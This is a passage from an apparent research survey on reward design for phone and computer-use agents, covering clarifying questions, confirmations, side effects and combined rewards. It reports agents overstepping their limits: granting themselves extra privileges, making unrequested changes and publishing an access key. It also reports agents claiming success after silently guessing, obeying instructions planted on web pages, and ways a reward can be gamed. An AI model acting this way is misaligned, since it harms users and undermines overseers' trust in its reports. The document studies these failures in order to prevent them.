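| 1 question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The budgets look better in the third column than in the last column. The models earned about 35 points out of 100 without asking any questions and 49 with unlimited questions. Limiting them to one question halved that improvement.

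The questions that agents asked beyond a budget of three earned only about 1.8 points of reward per unit of cost. The budget therefore makes a user better off if λ, the value they place on a unit of cost, is 3 points, but worse off if it is 1 point.

The number of questions a model asked was a poor guide to how much they helped. In the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Instructing the models to ask sparingly cut the attention cost by only 16%.

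In most of these tasks, the agent called software functions directly instead of operating a screen, so the exact savings may not carry over to GUI agents. A GUI agent can often find an answer by opening another page, so judging a question's value would require knowing which pages were available. The savings also depend on what counts as an interruption. When the researchers charged one unit for each exchange that the rules required, the savings fell to 38%, 26% and 17%.

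### Whether the cost matches what people find tiring

Two annotators read 120 pairs of conversations to test the formula against human opinion. In 60 pairs, both conversations contained the same number of questions but differed in attention cost by at least half a unit. Excluding ties, the annotators judged the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time.

Nearly all of this agreement came from question value, which alone matched the annotators 74% of the time. Reading effort alone matched them 57% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance, but the paired conversations differed little in reading effort. People seem to mind pointless questions more than slightly awkward ones. However, the annotators were reading transcripts, and someone interrupted while cooking dinner might judge the questions differently.

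Zhang and colleagues used the attention cost to evaluate models, not to train them. Training on it would reward the agent for exploiting weaknesses in the formula. For example, the basic charge applies to each message, so the agent can reduce the total charge by putting several questions in one message. Even without such training, the share of messages containing several questions rose from 52% with no limit to 64% with a budget of one. The readability score only mildly discourages this bundling. A designer could charge for each separate question instead, though a user may prefer one message with two short questions to two interruptions.

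The judge is another weak point. The study's judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, agreed with human annotators on a question's value 90% of the time, roughly as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Grok-4.6, given the same instructions, agreed with them 77% of the time. A designer who switches to a cheaper judge should first check how well it agrees with human annotators.

### Checking a question before asking it

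A budget limits how many questions the agent asks but does not help it choose them. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a memory-guided review. When the agent proposes a question, a second call to the same model compares it with a record of everything the user has said and a summary of what the agent has found. This second call can approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it if the answer is already available.

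With the same budgets, the review cut the attention cost by another 13% and lowered the reward by less than one point. It removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or below, but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or above. A reviewer without the memory removed good and bad questions alike, and the agent earned slightly less reward for the same attention cost. In attempt C, a reviewer that can see the user's earlier replies should block four of the five questions.

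The review also blocked questions it should have allowed. In the shopping tasks, it treated options on a product page as the customer's preferences. A list of available waist sizes, for example, does not show which size the customer wears. When the researchers required a specific reason for every block, the reward on these tasks rose by 5.2 points for the three models they tested.

Question value misses the questions an agent should have asked but didn't, because the judge scores only the questions it asks. Each shopping task withheld about seven requirements, and agents learned only 31% of them even when they could ask unlimited questions. A penalty on questions must be paired with an outcome check that fails the agent for buying the wrong thing, because otherwise the agent minimizes its penalty by asking nothing.

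### How phone agents ask

MobileWorld tests agents that operate a screen, and in 45 of its 201 tasks the agent needs a detail that only the user has. Annotators wrote a complete request, such as one to send an email to a particular address, then removed a critical part and checked that the phone did not contain it. A language model plays the user, has the missing detail, and declines to answer questions unrelated to the task.

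The table gives results for four models from 2025. In the first three rows, a smaller model worked out where to click.

| Model | Success on the 45 tasks | Questions per task | Interaction quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.2% | 1.11 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.4% | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS | 32.4% | 1.22 | 0.13 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the four on tasks that needed no question (55.6%), so its low score here probably comes more from asking too rarely than from trouble operating the phone. Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS asked the most questions but benefited much less from them than GPT-5 did from its own.

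The last column combines both errors in one number. A task that needs a question scores 1 ÷ c if the agent succeeds after asking c questions, and 0 if it fails or never asks. Kong and colleagues add up these scores and divide the total by the number of tasks that need a question (45) plus the number of other tasks in which the agent asked one. An agent that completed 30 of the 45 tasks with one question each would score 30 ÷ 45, or 0.67. If it also asked a question in 15 tasks that didn't need one, its score would fall to 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5.

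This works as a test score, but as a reward it would penalize questions heavily. A second question halves the credit for success, so asking it raises the expected reward only if it more than doubles the chance of success. In a task with two missing details, the penalty for the second question would be 0.5, about fourteen times the 0.036 penalty for B's question.

### Teaching an agent to ask

*MAI-UI Technical Report* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of phone agents trained by the developers of MobileWorld. The agents learn mainly from examples to ask the user questions. The developers write tasks with a critical detail missing. When the annotator or agent carrying out a task reaches the step that needs the detail, they ask a simulated user, receive a reply and continue. The developers then train the model to imitate the recorded attempts, some of which include several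 rounds of questions.

Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward for completing the task and a penalty for repeating an action or a short cycle of actions. The researchers list no penalty for questions. The repetition penalty would not deter attempt C either, because it ignores actions of the same type with different contents, and C's questions could all be worded differently. B and C would again score the same under this reward.

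The largest MAI-UI model completed 51.1% of the MobileWorld tasks that require a question, compared with 32.4% for Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS. This is good evidence that agents can learn to ask for missing details without a special reward for asking. But the success rate doesn't show how many questions the agent asked, which a penalty on questions would control.

*BlueLM-GUI*, another phone agent, also learns from examples when to ask. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes two separate actions. The agent uses one to ask for all the information missing from the instructions in a single question, and the other to hand control back to the user for confirmation before a payment or deletion. Because the actions are separate, a designer can penalize the first without discouraging the second.

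Some researchers reward the form of a question instead of penalizing the model for asking. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) uses a version of GRPO to train a model to ask for clarification when a question about an image is ambiguous. A clarifying question earns 0.5 if it ends with a question mark and has fewer than 50 words, and loses 0.5 otherwise. It earns up to 0.3 more for differing from the user's original question, plus a reward for targeting the missing information.

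That is reasonable when the system has already decided to ask and only needs good wording, but it would be dangerous for a GUI agent that decides for itself whether to ask. "Do you like the colour blue?" would score 0.8 for its form and novelty, so the agent could increase its reward by asking it during any purchase. A designer can avoid this by using such scores only to reduce the penalty for a question, never to turn the penalty into a reward.

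### Pauses for people who cannot see the screen

Sighted users can sometimes catch a bad guess by watching the agent. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a web agent to four blind and low-vision people, who can't do this, for a week and collected 576 requests that the websites could fulfil. In 182 of these, the agent reported success even though the request had left a choice open. One participant wanted the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several flavours at the same price without mentioning the others.

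The researchers later discussed the agent's guesses with the participants. In 95% of cases, the participants had not known there was a choice. A reward based on complaints or corrections would have missed nearly all of these guesses.

Morae is an agent that pauses at such points and presents the options. It relies on prompting, not training with a reward. At each step, the model checks whether several options fit the request or the user has left something out. If so, it gathers enough information for the user to decide, then pauses.

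Peng and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's Operator on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause.

| Agent | Success when a pause was needed | Success when no pause was needed | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 53.1% |

The overall rates are almost equal, but the agents have opposite strengths. Morae paused at about 70% of the points where it should have, but about 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or too early. Which agent is better depends on how often users leave choices open, so a training set of ambiguous tasks would favour an agent that interrupts too much in ordinary use.

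Ten blind and low-vision people then tried both agents. They took longer with Morae (129 seconds per task, against 87 with Operator), but completed more tasks on average (5.5 against 3.9) and made more choices that matched their preferences. All ten preferred Morae. The pauses may not fully explain these results, because Morae's sound cues and accessible menus probably contributed. Still, a reward for speed would have favoured Operator, which these users liked less.

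One participant was happy to let the agent proceed alone but expected others to want more frequent pauses, and suggested letting each user set the frequency. That setting corresponds to λ in the utility formula. A designer could vary λ during training and tell the agent its value each time, so that one agent learns to ask more or fewer questions depending on the user's preference. The penalty for asking would then have to be part of the reward, as it is in PPP, a training method that penalises an agent for the effort its questions require from the user.

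## Unrequested actions and confirmation before consequential ones

Penalizing questions doesn't discourage changes the user never asked for, such as the subscription the agent started in attempt A by leaving a preselected box checked. To discourage these changes, the designer has to detect them. The agent also needs to check with the user before a consequential action, meaning one that is costly or hard to undo, such as paying, sending or deleting.

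### Why completion checks miss side effects

A completion check lists what should be true at the end of the task. People write it from the request, which usually names one or two changes. Hardly anyone also lists what should stay the same, which includes every other file, message, order and setting the agent can reach.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a study of agents that work in business software, acknowledges that an agent can pass its checks even if it creates the requested record twice or changes something the task didn't mention. The researchers therefore looked at tasks that asked only for information, where any change is unrequested. One agent made changes in 9 of 465 such tasks and the other in 2 of 466.

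The rate is much higher when there are more ways for a task to go wrong. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The figure was 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal, which a completion check would pass. Ambiguous requests were the riskiest, but the rate averaged 8.4% even on tasks with no ambiguity.

Some unrequested actions do serious damage. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long desktop tasks, an agent could successfully upload a software project but publish a secret access key with it. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 got stuck, they tended to give themselves extra privileges instead of asking the user for help. A reward for completion alone reinforces that behaviour whenever it helps the agent finish the task.

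Failed attempts can do damage too, as *LegacyWorld* (2026) points out for agents that operate older office software. Attempt D, which bought nothing and left the account untouched, gets an outcome reward of 0. An agent that bought nothing but started the subscription would get the same reward.

### Comparing the software before and after

One remedy is to compare the state of the software before and after the attempt and treat any change the task did not call for as a side effect. *StateForge* (2026) uses this comparison as a GRPO reward for agents that call software functions directly. The score ranges from 0 to 1, falls with each unintended change, and reaches 1 only when the actual changes exactly match the intended ones. It makes up 90% of the training reward, and correct formatting makes up the rest.

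A simple illustrative version divides the number of intended changes the agent made by the number of all changes it made, intended and unrequested. Attempt A made the one intended change and one extra, so it scores 0.5. B and C score 1, and D scores 0. The advantages are −0.30 for A, +0.90 for B and C, and −1.51 for D. Training now discourages A, whereas it slightly reinforced A under the partial-credit script, which gave A 0.75.

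Software changes many things by itself. An order lowers the shop's stock, triggers a confirmation email and adds an entry to the browsing history. The designer has to specify which changes the reward should ignore. The reward will penalise good attempts if it ignores too few changes and miss damage if it ignores too many.

TaskVM, the display that Yang and colleagues built, takes a narrower approach. It lists what should change and what must not, and a separate model checks both lists against fresh screenshots. The task counts as done only if both lists hold. On 36 tasks, TaskVM met every applicable requirement in 21, compared with 18 for an agent using the same model without the lists, but it took about 2.2 times as long to run. The list of protected facts is short enough to check, but it protects only what somebody thought to name, and few people would think to include "no new subscription"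 unless they had already been signed up for one by surprise.

Comparing states also misses harm that leaves them unchanged. For example, an agent could paste a password into a public chat without changing any of the files being compared. The designer also has to allow negative scores, because if the score cannot fall below 0, an attempt that achieves nothing scores 0 whether or not it does damage.

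### Detecting off-task actions

The alternative is to examine the trajectory, as the Universal Verifier does in its separate pass for side effects. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) check each action before the agent carries it out. They count an action as aligned if it serves the user's request and not somebody else's instructions, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and could reasonably contribute to the task. An inefficient or unsuccessful action can still be aligned, such as opening the wrong menu while looking for a setting.

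The researchers sort the other actions into three categories. In malicious instruction following, the agent obeys text that an attacker has planted on a web page or in a document. In harmful unintended behaviour, the agent exposes, corrupts or blocks something by mistake, without being attacked. Other task-irrelevant behaviour is harmless but unconnected to the request, such as opening an unrelated application.

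Three people labelled each of 2,264 actions from 558 trajectories. Of the 1,000 misaligned actions, 562 followed malicious instructions, 210 were harmful mistakes and 228 were irrelevant. Harmful mistakes are rare in normal use, so the researchers created examples by inserting a plausible mistake, such as deleting a file, into otherwise ordinary attempts.

The DeAction detector first runs a quick check that approves actions that are clearly part of the task. For any other action, a model looks for planted instructions, works out what the action would do, predicts its consequences and compares them with the request. With GPT-5.1 Thinking, 89.9% of the actions DeAction flagged were misaligned, and it caught 76.8% of all misaligned actions. When two earlier methods using the same model flagged an action, they were right about 56% and 61% of the time. Attacks were the easiest to detect, and mistakes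 that arise within the agent, such as leaving a subscription option ticked, were harder.

When DeAction flags an action, it explains the problem to the agent, which can then propose a different action. The table shows the results of adding DeAction, using GPT-5.1 Instant, to three working agents.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, without → with DeAction | Ordinary OSWorld tasks completed, without → with DeAction |
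|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI CUA | 42% → 4% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

Protection from attacks improved greatly, and task success barely moved on average. The checks took about a quarter of the time of each step.

These results support using the detector as a safeguard while the agent works, where a false alarm only leads to a second look. Using it as a penalty in training would be riskier. Nearly half the actions in the test set were misaligned, and the detector wrongly flagged about 7% of the good ones. If only 2% of actions in ordinary training were misaligned, fewer than one flag in five would be correct. If the errors are independent, a faultless attempt of 20 steps would have a 76% chance of at least one false flag, and the chance would be higher for longer attempts. A designer who wants to penalise side effects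 this way should use flags to select attempts for a closer check of the final state, and penalise only harm that the check confirms.

### Lists of actions that need approval

A designer can also list in advance the kinds of action that the agent must not take without approval. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) provides a starting point with its list of actions agents take by accident: deleting files, completing purchases or subscriptions, sending messages, sharing private data, and changing account or network settings. The written policy in *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) adds more specific rules, requiring the agent to identify and preview the exact files it will affect before deleting or overwriting any, and to check for secrets in anything it is about to publish.

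Such a list should describe effects, because an agent can often produce the same effect in more than one way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a filter had judged a command by its text and missed its effect. For example, a rule that blocks the standard delete command does not stop an agent from deleting the file with a short program. Similarly, in a GUI, a button labelled "Continue" may place an order.

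*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that, among its first 94 participants, people who wrote a permission policy blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved actions as they came up.

A list would help with attempt A. Placing an order is on the list, so the agent would have to stop at the checkout page, where the monthly charge is visible. The subscription itself would not trigger a stop, because the agent took no separate action to start it.

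### Scoring the repair

Prevention sometimes fails, and a reward that treats all damage alike gives the agent no reason to repair it. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked what people want from an agent that has already caused harm and turned the answers into a score.

The researchers had a language model write 775 scenarios in which an agent had done damage, along with possible plans for repairing it. Twenty people compared plans and explained their choices, which produced eight qualities, including speed, comprehensiveness, focus on the core problem, and avoiding new harm. Another 230 people then rated pairs of plans on these qualities and chose the plan from each pair that they would want the agent to carry out, giving 1,130 comparisons.

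To turn choices into a score, the researchers trained a small language model to give the chosen plan in each pair a higher number than the rejected one. In the usual form of this training, the scores R₁ and R₂ imply a probability that a person prefers the first plan:

P(plan 1 preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Equal scores imply an even chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1 point implies a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

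People preferred plans that were fast and narrowly focused. With the other qualities held equal, an extra point for speed on the five-point scale raised the odds of choosing a plan by about 29%, and an extra point for focus raised them by 28%. An extra point for comprehensiveness lowered the odds by 27%. In the ink cartridge example, these results favour a plan that cancels the subscription and tells the user over one that returns the order, audits the account and writes a report.

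The other five qualities, including avoiding new harm, had no clear effect, but the estimate for avoiding new harm is so imprecise that its true effect could be as large as that of speed. People's preferences also varied with the situation. For instance, respect for the user's choices counted for more in scenarios about mental health support.

Li and colleagues used the score to choose between recovery plans, without training the agent on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed ten plans, the scoring model picked one, and the agent carried it out. They tested this on 50 desktop tasks, such as dealing with a confidential spreadsheet the agent had posted in a public channel. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people would prefer the result to the unaided agent's 67% of the time.

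The score is a weak basis for a training reward because people often disagreed. For 130 pairs that two people judged independently, Cohen's kappa was 0.15, not far above chance. It would be safer to use the score to rank repairs of the same damage and to set the penalty for the damage separately. An agent that starts a subscription and then cancels it should still score below one that never started it. Otherwise, training could reward the agent for causing problems it knows how to fix.

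### When a single action deserves a check

The rule for clarifying questions also applies to confirmations, where the benefit is the harm that the user prevents. Let q be the probability that the action is wrong, L the extra cost of finding out afterwards instead of before, and C the cost of the check to the user. Acting without a check has an expected cost of q × L. If the user always catches the error, checking costs C. The agent should therefore confirm when

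q × L > C

Users do not catch everything. If they catch a share k of errors, the expected cost with a check is C + (1 − k) × q × L, and the agent should confirm when

k × q × L > C

In the table, a completed task is worth 1 and a check carries a penalty of 0.036, the same as in the printer question. The penalties for errors are illustrative.

| Action | Cost of an error | Confirm if the chance of error exceeds | The same, if the user catches half of errors |
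|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a menu | 0.02 | never | never |
| Ordering a cartridge that the shop takes back | 0.5 | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| Sending money to another account | 10 | 0.36% | 0.72% |

This agrees with what users say they want. Like the participants in Cheng and colleagues' study, the blind participants in *Are We There Yet?* (2026) wanted the agent to check with them before hard-to-undo actions such as deleting content. Some tests let the agent skip this check. For example, *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reproduces instructions for an agent on OSWorld that include "You can act without asking for confirmation." A success rate from such a test doesn't show whether the agent would check with a real user.

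### Placing checks in a long task

The rule for a single action doesn't account for the work that follows that action. If the agent chooses the wrong dates at step 3 of a travel booking, every later step may need redoing. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where to place checks so that the whole task takes the least time.

They began by watching eight people supervise real agents. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the work. When something was wrong, people usually confirmed that the result was wrong, went through the history from the start to find the first bad step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest.

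The model puts a time on each part of this routine. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. Let c be the time to confirm a result, d the time to inspect one step, f the time to explain a correction, and r the time for the agent to redo one step. In the general model these can differ from step to step. The expected time from step i to the end is

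T(i, j) = c + P(no error by step j) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [(m − i) × d + f + (j − m + 1) × r + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. V(j) is the expected time from step j onwards if the remaining checks are in the best places, and is 0 after the final check. The second term covers the case with no error. The third covers an error at step m, where the user inspects the steps up to m and explains the correction, the agent redoes steps m to j, and the process continues from step m − 1. A computer can work backwards from the end of the task to find the best place for each check.

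A task with two steps shows the trade-off. There is always a check at the end, so the only choice is whether to add one after step 1. Let each step be right with probability p, and leave out f, since every error needs explaining whenever the user finds it. The formula then reduces to adding the check when

(1 − p) × r + p × (1 − p) × d > p × c

Checking after step 1 can save time in two ways. If step 1 is wrong, the agent has not yet spent time on step 2. If step 1 is right and step 2 is wrong, the user has one fewer step to inspect. These savings have to be weighed against the time the additional check takes when step 1 was right.

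Suppose confirming takes 5 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5, and redoing one takes 20.

| Chance that each step is right | Expected time with the early check | Expected time with a final check only |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25.0 seconds | 26.0 seconds |
| 90% | 16.7 seconds | 14.4 seconds |

With these times, the early check saves time only if the agent gets fewer than about 83% of steps right. In a longer task, an early mistake wastes more work, so checks can save time even when the agent is more accurate than that.

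Zhou and colleagues state four assumptions: results are clearly right or wrong, the user does not know the task well and so reviews it from the beginning, errors spread to later steps, and once a user has verified a step, everything before it is correct. The formula also assumes that users find the error, but in the preliminary study they missed it in 5 of 40 trials.

The researchers then tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent in a shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks along the way and once with a check only at the end. The simulated agent made the same kind of mistake at the same point in both versions.

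Intermediate checks reduced average time from 264.70 seconds to 228.86 (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Checks saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation also took 38% less time on average, because the user had fewer steps to think about.

The comparison overstates how much time the checks would save in everyday use, because every attempt in it contained a mistake. At the error rates the researchers assumed, about a third of attempts would contain no mistakes, and the extra checks would only make those slower. A more reliable agent would have even more attempts without mistakes. The preference for checks may hold up better than the time saving, since 83% of participants also agreed that the checks helped to prevent harmful errors.

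The model accounts only for time, so it treats a wrong payment as a step to redo, even if the money is gone. The researchers leave mandatory checks for high-stakes actions to future work. A designer can use the schedule for steps that the agent can redo, and the rule for single actions, with a suitably large L, for steps that it cannot redo.

### When people approve everything

The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected suggest that a check is worth less when the user has already answered many, which neither calculation takes into account. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide, for instance because it showed a command but not the files the command would change. The researchers conclude that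 excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

The damage was permanent in 40% of the public complaints where the outcome was known. Complaints can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because people don't report prompts that worked.

The experiment on permission policies gives a more direct measure of how closely people read prompts. Depending on the condition, participants approved 40%, 46% or 67% of the overreaching actions shown in prompts. In the rule for a single action, k would be between about 0.33 and 0.6. At 0.33, the wrong-cartridge order is worth confirming only if the chance of error exceeds about 22%, instead of 7.2%.

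Approvals are poor training data. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described repeatedly approving requests out of fatigue or pressure to deliver. If the reward treats each approval as evidence that the user was happy for the agent to proceed, the agent learns most from people who approve requests without reading them.

Making more actions reversible can reduce confirmation prompts. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds the agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user mainly for access that can't be undone, such as reading a secret. On 112 routine tasks, it cut interruptions for the coding agent Claude Code from 0.9 per task to 0.4, with success at 99% compared with 98%. Shopping carts and unsent drafts similarly let a GUI agent work freely until the final click.

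The agent can also question itself at that click. *SEAM* (2026) paused agents on the final review page and asked them whether to submit it as it stood. This lowered the rate at which agents confirmed harmful actions by 5 to 12 points and reduced success on harmless tasks by less than 3 points. The reduction in harmful confirmations was 17 to 27 points when the crucial fact was on the review page, as the subscription is in attempt A. When the agent had read the fact several steps earlier, in an email, asking made almost no difference. This check requires nothing from the user, so it makes sense to run it first and save the user's attention for the remaining cases.

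### The price of confirmation for the agent and the user

Confirmations also take effort from the agent. Gao (2026), in *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces*, tested how well familiar design principles suit agents and found that adding confirmation steps to the interface increased the effort the agent needed to complete the tested tasks. Gao notes that the experiments did not measure the mental load on people or the safety value of confirming, so the result does not justify removing confirmations. But a reward with a speed bonus would penalize the agent for every confirmation step.

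It is less clear that more control has a downside for people. Average trust in TaskVM was 5.54 out of 7, compared with 4.36 for the conversational interface. Eleven of the 37 participants rolled back some of the agent's work with TaskVM, and two did so with the conversational interface.

Participants took a median of 85.3 seconds to intervene with TaskVM, compared with 65.7. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44), so it remains unclear whether better control slows people down. Greater trust did not come with better corrections. When participants intervened, they made the right correction at that point in 12 of 35 cases with each interface. Designers should therefore not treat trust as a substitute for checking what the agent did.

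### What the reward should charge

The reward can apply the same penalty to most confirmations as to questions, since both take the same amount of the user's attention. But the first confirmation of an action on the approval list should carry no penalty. If every good attempt has to include that confirmation, penalising it cannot help the agent choose between good attempts and can only favour attempts that skip it. For the same reason, the designer should leave the confirmation and the user's reply out of any step count.

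The reward should penalise a missing confirmation even when the action turns out to be right. Suppose an unconfirmed payment goes wrong once in 200 times and an error does 10 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.05, so a confirmation that burdens the user by 0.036 is worthwhile. Now suppose four of the eight attempts in a group confirm and four don't. In 98% of such groups, none of the unconfirmed payments goes wrong. If the reward penalises only confirmations and actual errors, GRPO gives the attempts that confirmed an advantage of −1 in all those groups, and the agent learns to stop confirming. Penalising each missing confirmation by 0.05, and not penalising the required one, changes that advantage to +1, so the agent can learn to confirm without first making a rare, harmful error.

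The charge for an irreversible error determines how much risk the agent will take. Let success earn 1, stopping with an honest report earn 0, and an irreversible error earn −H. Acting is better than stopping when (1 − q) > q × H, which means when

q < 1 ÷ (1 + H)

With H at 1, the agent should act at any error probability below 50%. With H at 9 the limit is 10%, and with H at 99 it is 1%. If the error earns 0, as it does under a plain outcome check, acting is never worse than stopping, however likely the error. Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the designer's control, as it does with the speed bonus, because in a group that contains only successes and one kind of error, the advantages are the same whether H is 9 or 99.

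The reward should penalize repairable damage less than permanent damage, with a penalty that reflects the time and money the repair takes. Yang and colleagues divide actions into three groups: those the agent can fully undo, such as ticking a box on a form it has not submitted; those it can only compensate for, such as sending a mistaken message, which it can follow with a correction; and those that are irreversible. An unwanted subscription belongs in the second group if the user can cancel it, and the penalty should include any payment they do not get back.

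The user's approval should remove these penalties only if the confirmation prompt included the relevant facts. If an agent asks "Buy the black cartridge for $32?" and the purchase also starts a monthly subscription, the agent should still receive the full penalty for the subscription when the user says yes. The prompt should name the item, the total, any repeated payment and whether the user can cancel.

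The simulated user who answers these prompts in training also affects what the agent learns. If this user catches every error, confirmation seems to be a complete safeguard, and the agent may ask about uncertain actions instead of resolving the uncertainty itself. Confirmation seems useless if the user always approves. The simulated user should therefore miss some errors, at a rate taken from experiments with people, and miss more as the number of prompts grows.

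## Combining the terms into one reward

GRPO needs one number for each attempt, so a designer with separate scores for completion, speed, questions and side effects has to combine them. The main options are to take a weighted sum, let one failed condition cancel the rest, set hard limits, or train several agents that balance the scores differently.

### The four attempts under a weighted sum

In a weighted sum, every term has a price. For the ink cartridge, the reward could be

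R = speed score − λ × attention cost − s

The speed score falls with each step and is 0 if the attempt fails. The attention cost is the penalty for the agent's questions, and λ is its weight. The last term, s, penalizes the unwanted subscription and applies only to attempt A.

The question "Which printer?" counts as 1.2 units, so at a penalty of 0.03 per unit it subtracts 0.036 from the reward. C asks the same question and four needless ones. If each needless question counts as 2.0 units (rounded from the earlier 2.1), C's total is 9.2 units, a penalty of 0.276.

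| Attempt | Speed score | Charge for questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.852 | 0 | 0.852 − s |
| B | 0.787 | 0.036 | 0.751 |
| C | 0.670 | 0.276 | 0.394 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B now scores well above C, as most users would want. But A beats B unless the penalty for the subscription is more than about 0.10, roughly the penalty for three questions like "Which printer?". Most people would rather answer three short questions than discover and cancel a subscription, so a designer who thought about it would set a higher penalty. If the designer never thought of subscriptions, there would be no penalty and A would score highest.

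Training can still reinforce A even when B ranks first, because D's low reward pulls down the group's average. In this group, A's advantage stays positive until the penalty s exceeds about 0.47. The table shows the advantages at several values of s, and with a gate that sets A's reward to zero.

| Charge for the subscription | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.05 | +0.75 | −0.31 | −1.49 |
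| 0.20 | +0.70 | +1.04 | −0.19 | −1.55 |
| 0.50 | −0.08 | +1.42 | +0.07 | −1.41 |
| Gate | −0.91 | +1.49 | +0.34 | −0.91 |

The penalties also depend on one another. If the designer doubles the decay rate of the speed score to make the agent faster, the penalty needed to put B ahead of A rises from 0.10 to 0.14. The combined reward penalizes each question twice, because a question also counts as a step. Leaving questions out of the step count would raise B's reward to 0.767 and C's to 0.465.

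### When a gate is too blunt

A gate rules out A whatever the other weights are. No amount of speed can make up for the subscription, so the designer doesn't have to estimate how much the subscription harms the user. Gates suit conditions that the designer would never trade away, provided that the verifier can detect violations reliably and the agent already meets the conditions fairly often.

The gate gives the agent little to learn from if the agent rarely meets its condition. Suppose the agent leaves the subscription ticked in 95% of its attempts. In about two-thirds of groups of eight, all eight attempts would then score 0. A false alarm also wipes out the whole reward for a good attempt.

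Like the stricter outcome reward, a gate gives every failure the same score, however bad it was. A and D both score 0, and so would an agent that deleted the user's files. The designer can separate these cases by subtracting a penalty for damage after applying the gate, so that A falls below 0 and D does not. The penalties for questions also need a limit. Without one, a successful attempt with enough questions could score below 0, and the agent would score higher by violating the gate.

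### Why changing a weight may have little effect

Weights also control training less precisely than they seem to. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, because keeping a response short is much easier than answering correctly, and the model learned to do it at all three weights. The model clearly exceeded the limit more often only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

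Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. On problems from the AIME competition, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with the paper's own method, GDPO. More responses exceeded the length limit, but lowering the length reward's weight now steadily loosened the limit, as expected.

Giving a bonus only when the agent completes the task is a mild form of gating, and the speed bonuses in MobileGUI-RL and MobileRL work this way. Penalties for damage should still apply when the agent fails.

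GDPO preserves information that GRPO can lose when it adds the rewards before normalising them. In a group of two attempts, GRPO computes the same advantages for totals of 0 and 1 as for totals of 0 and 2, even though the second attempt met one goal in the first case and two in the other. GDPO keeps this difference by normalising each reward separately within the group, then adding the results. The drawback is that normalisation also removes the effect of penalty sizes the designer chose deliberately. A penalty of 0.03 per unit of attention gives the same result as one of 0.30, so the designer has to express the priority through a separate weight on the normalised term.

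Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, identify another way in which a sum can overturn the main goal. Suppose the primary reward is 1 for buying the cartridge without a subscription, which gives A, B, C and D advantages of −1, +1, +1 and −1. A secondary reward combines speed and questions but, by mistake, also pays failed attempts, so D earns 0.905 for stopping after five steps. Normalised separately and added with equal weight, the two rewards give this result:

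| Attempt | Primary advantage | Secondary advantage | Sum | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +0.63 | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| B | +1 | +0.13 | +1.13 | +1.13 |
| C | +1 | −1.66 | −0.66 | +0.07 |
| D | −1 | +0.90 | −0.10 | −0.28 |

In the sum, C ranks last although it bought exactly what the user asked for. The last column uses the researchers' alternative, PAPO. When the two advantages agree in sign, PAPO adds them. When they conflict, it shrinks the primary advantage towards zero but never past it:

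primary × [1 − tanh(α × |secondary| ÷ |primary|)]

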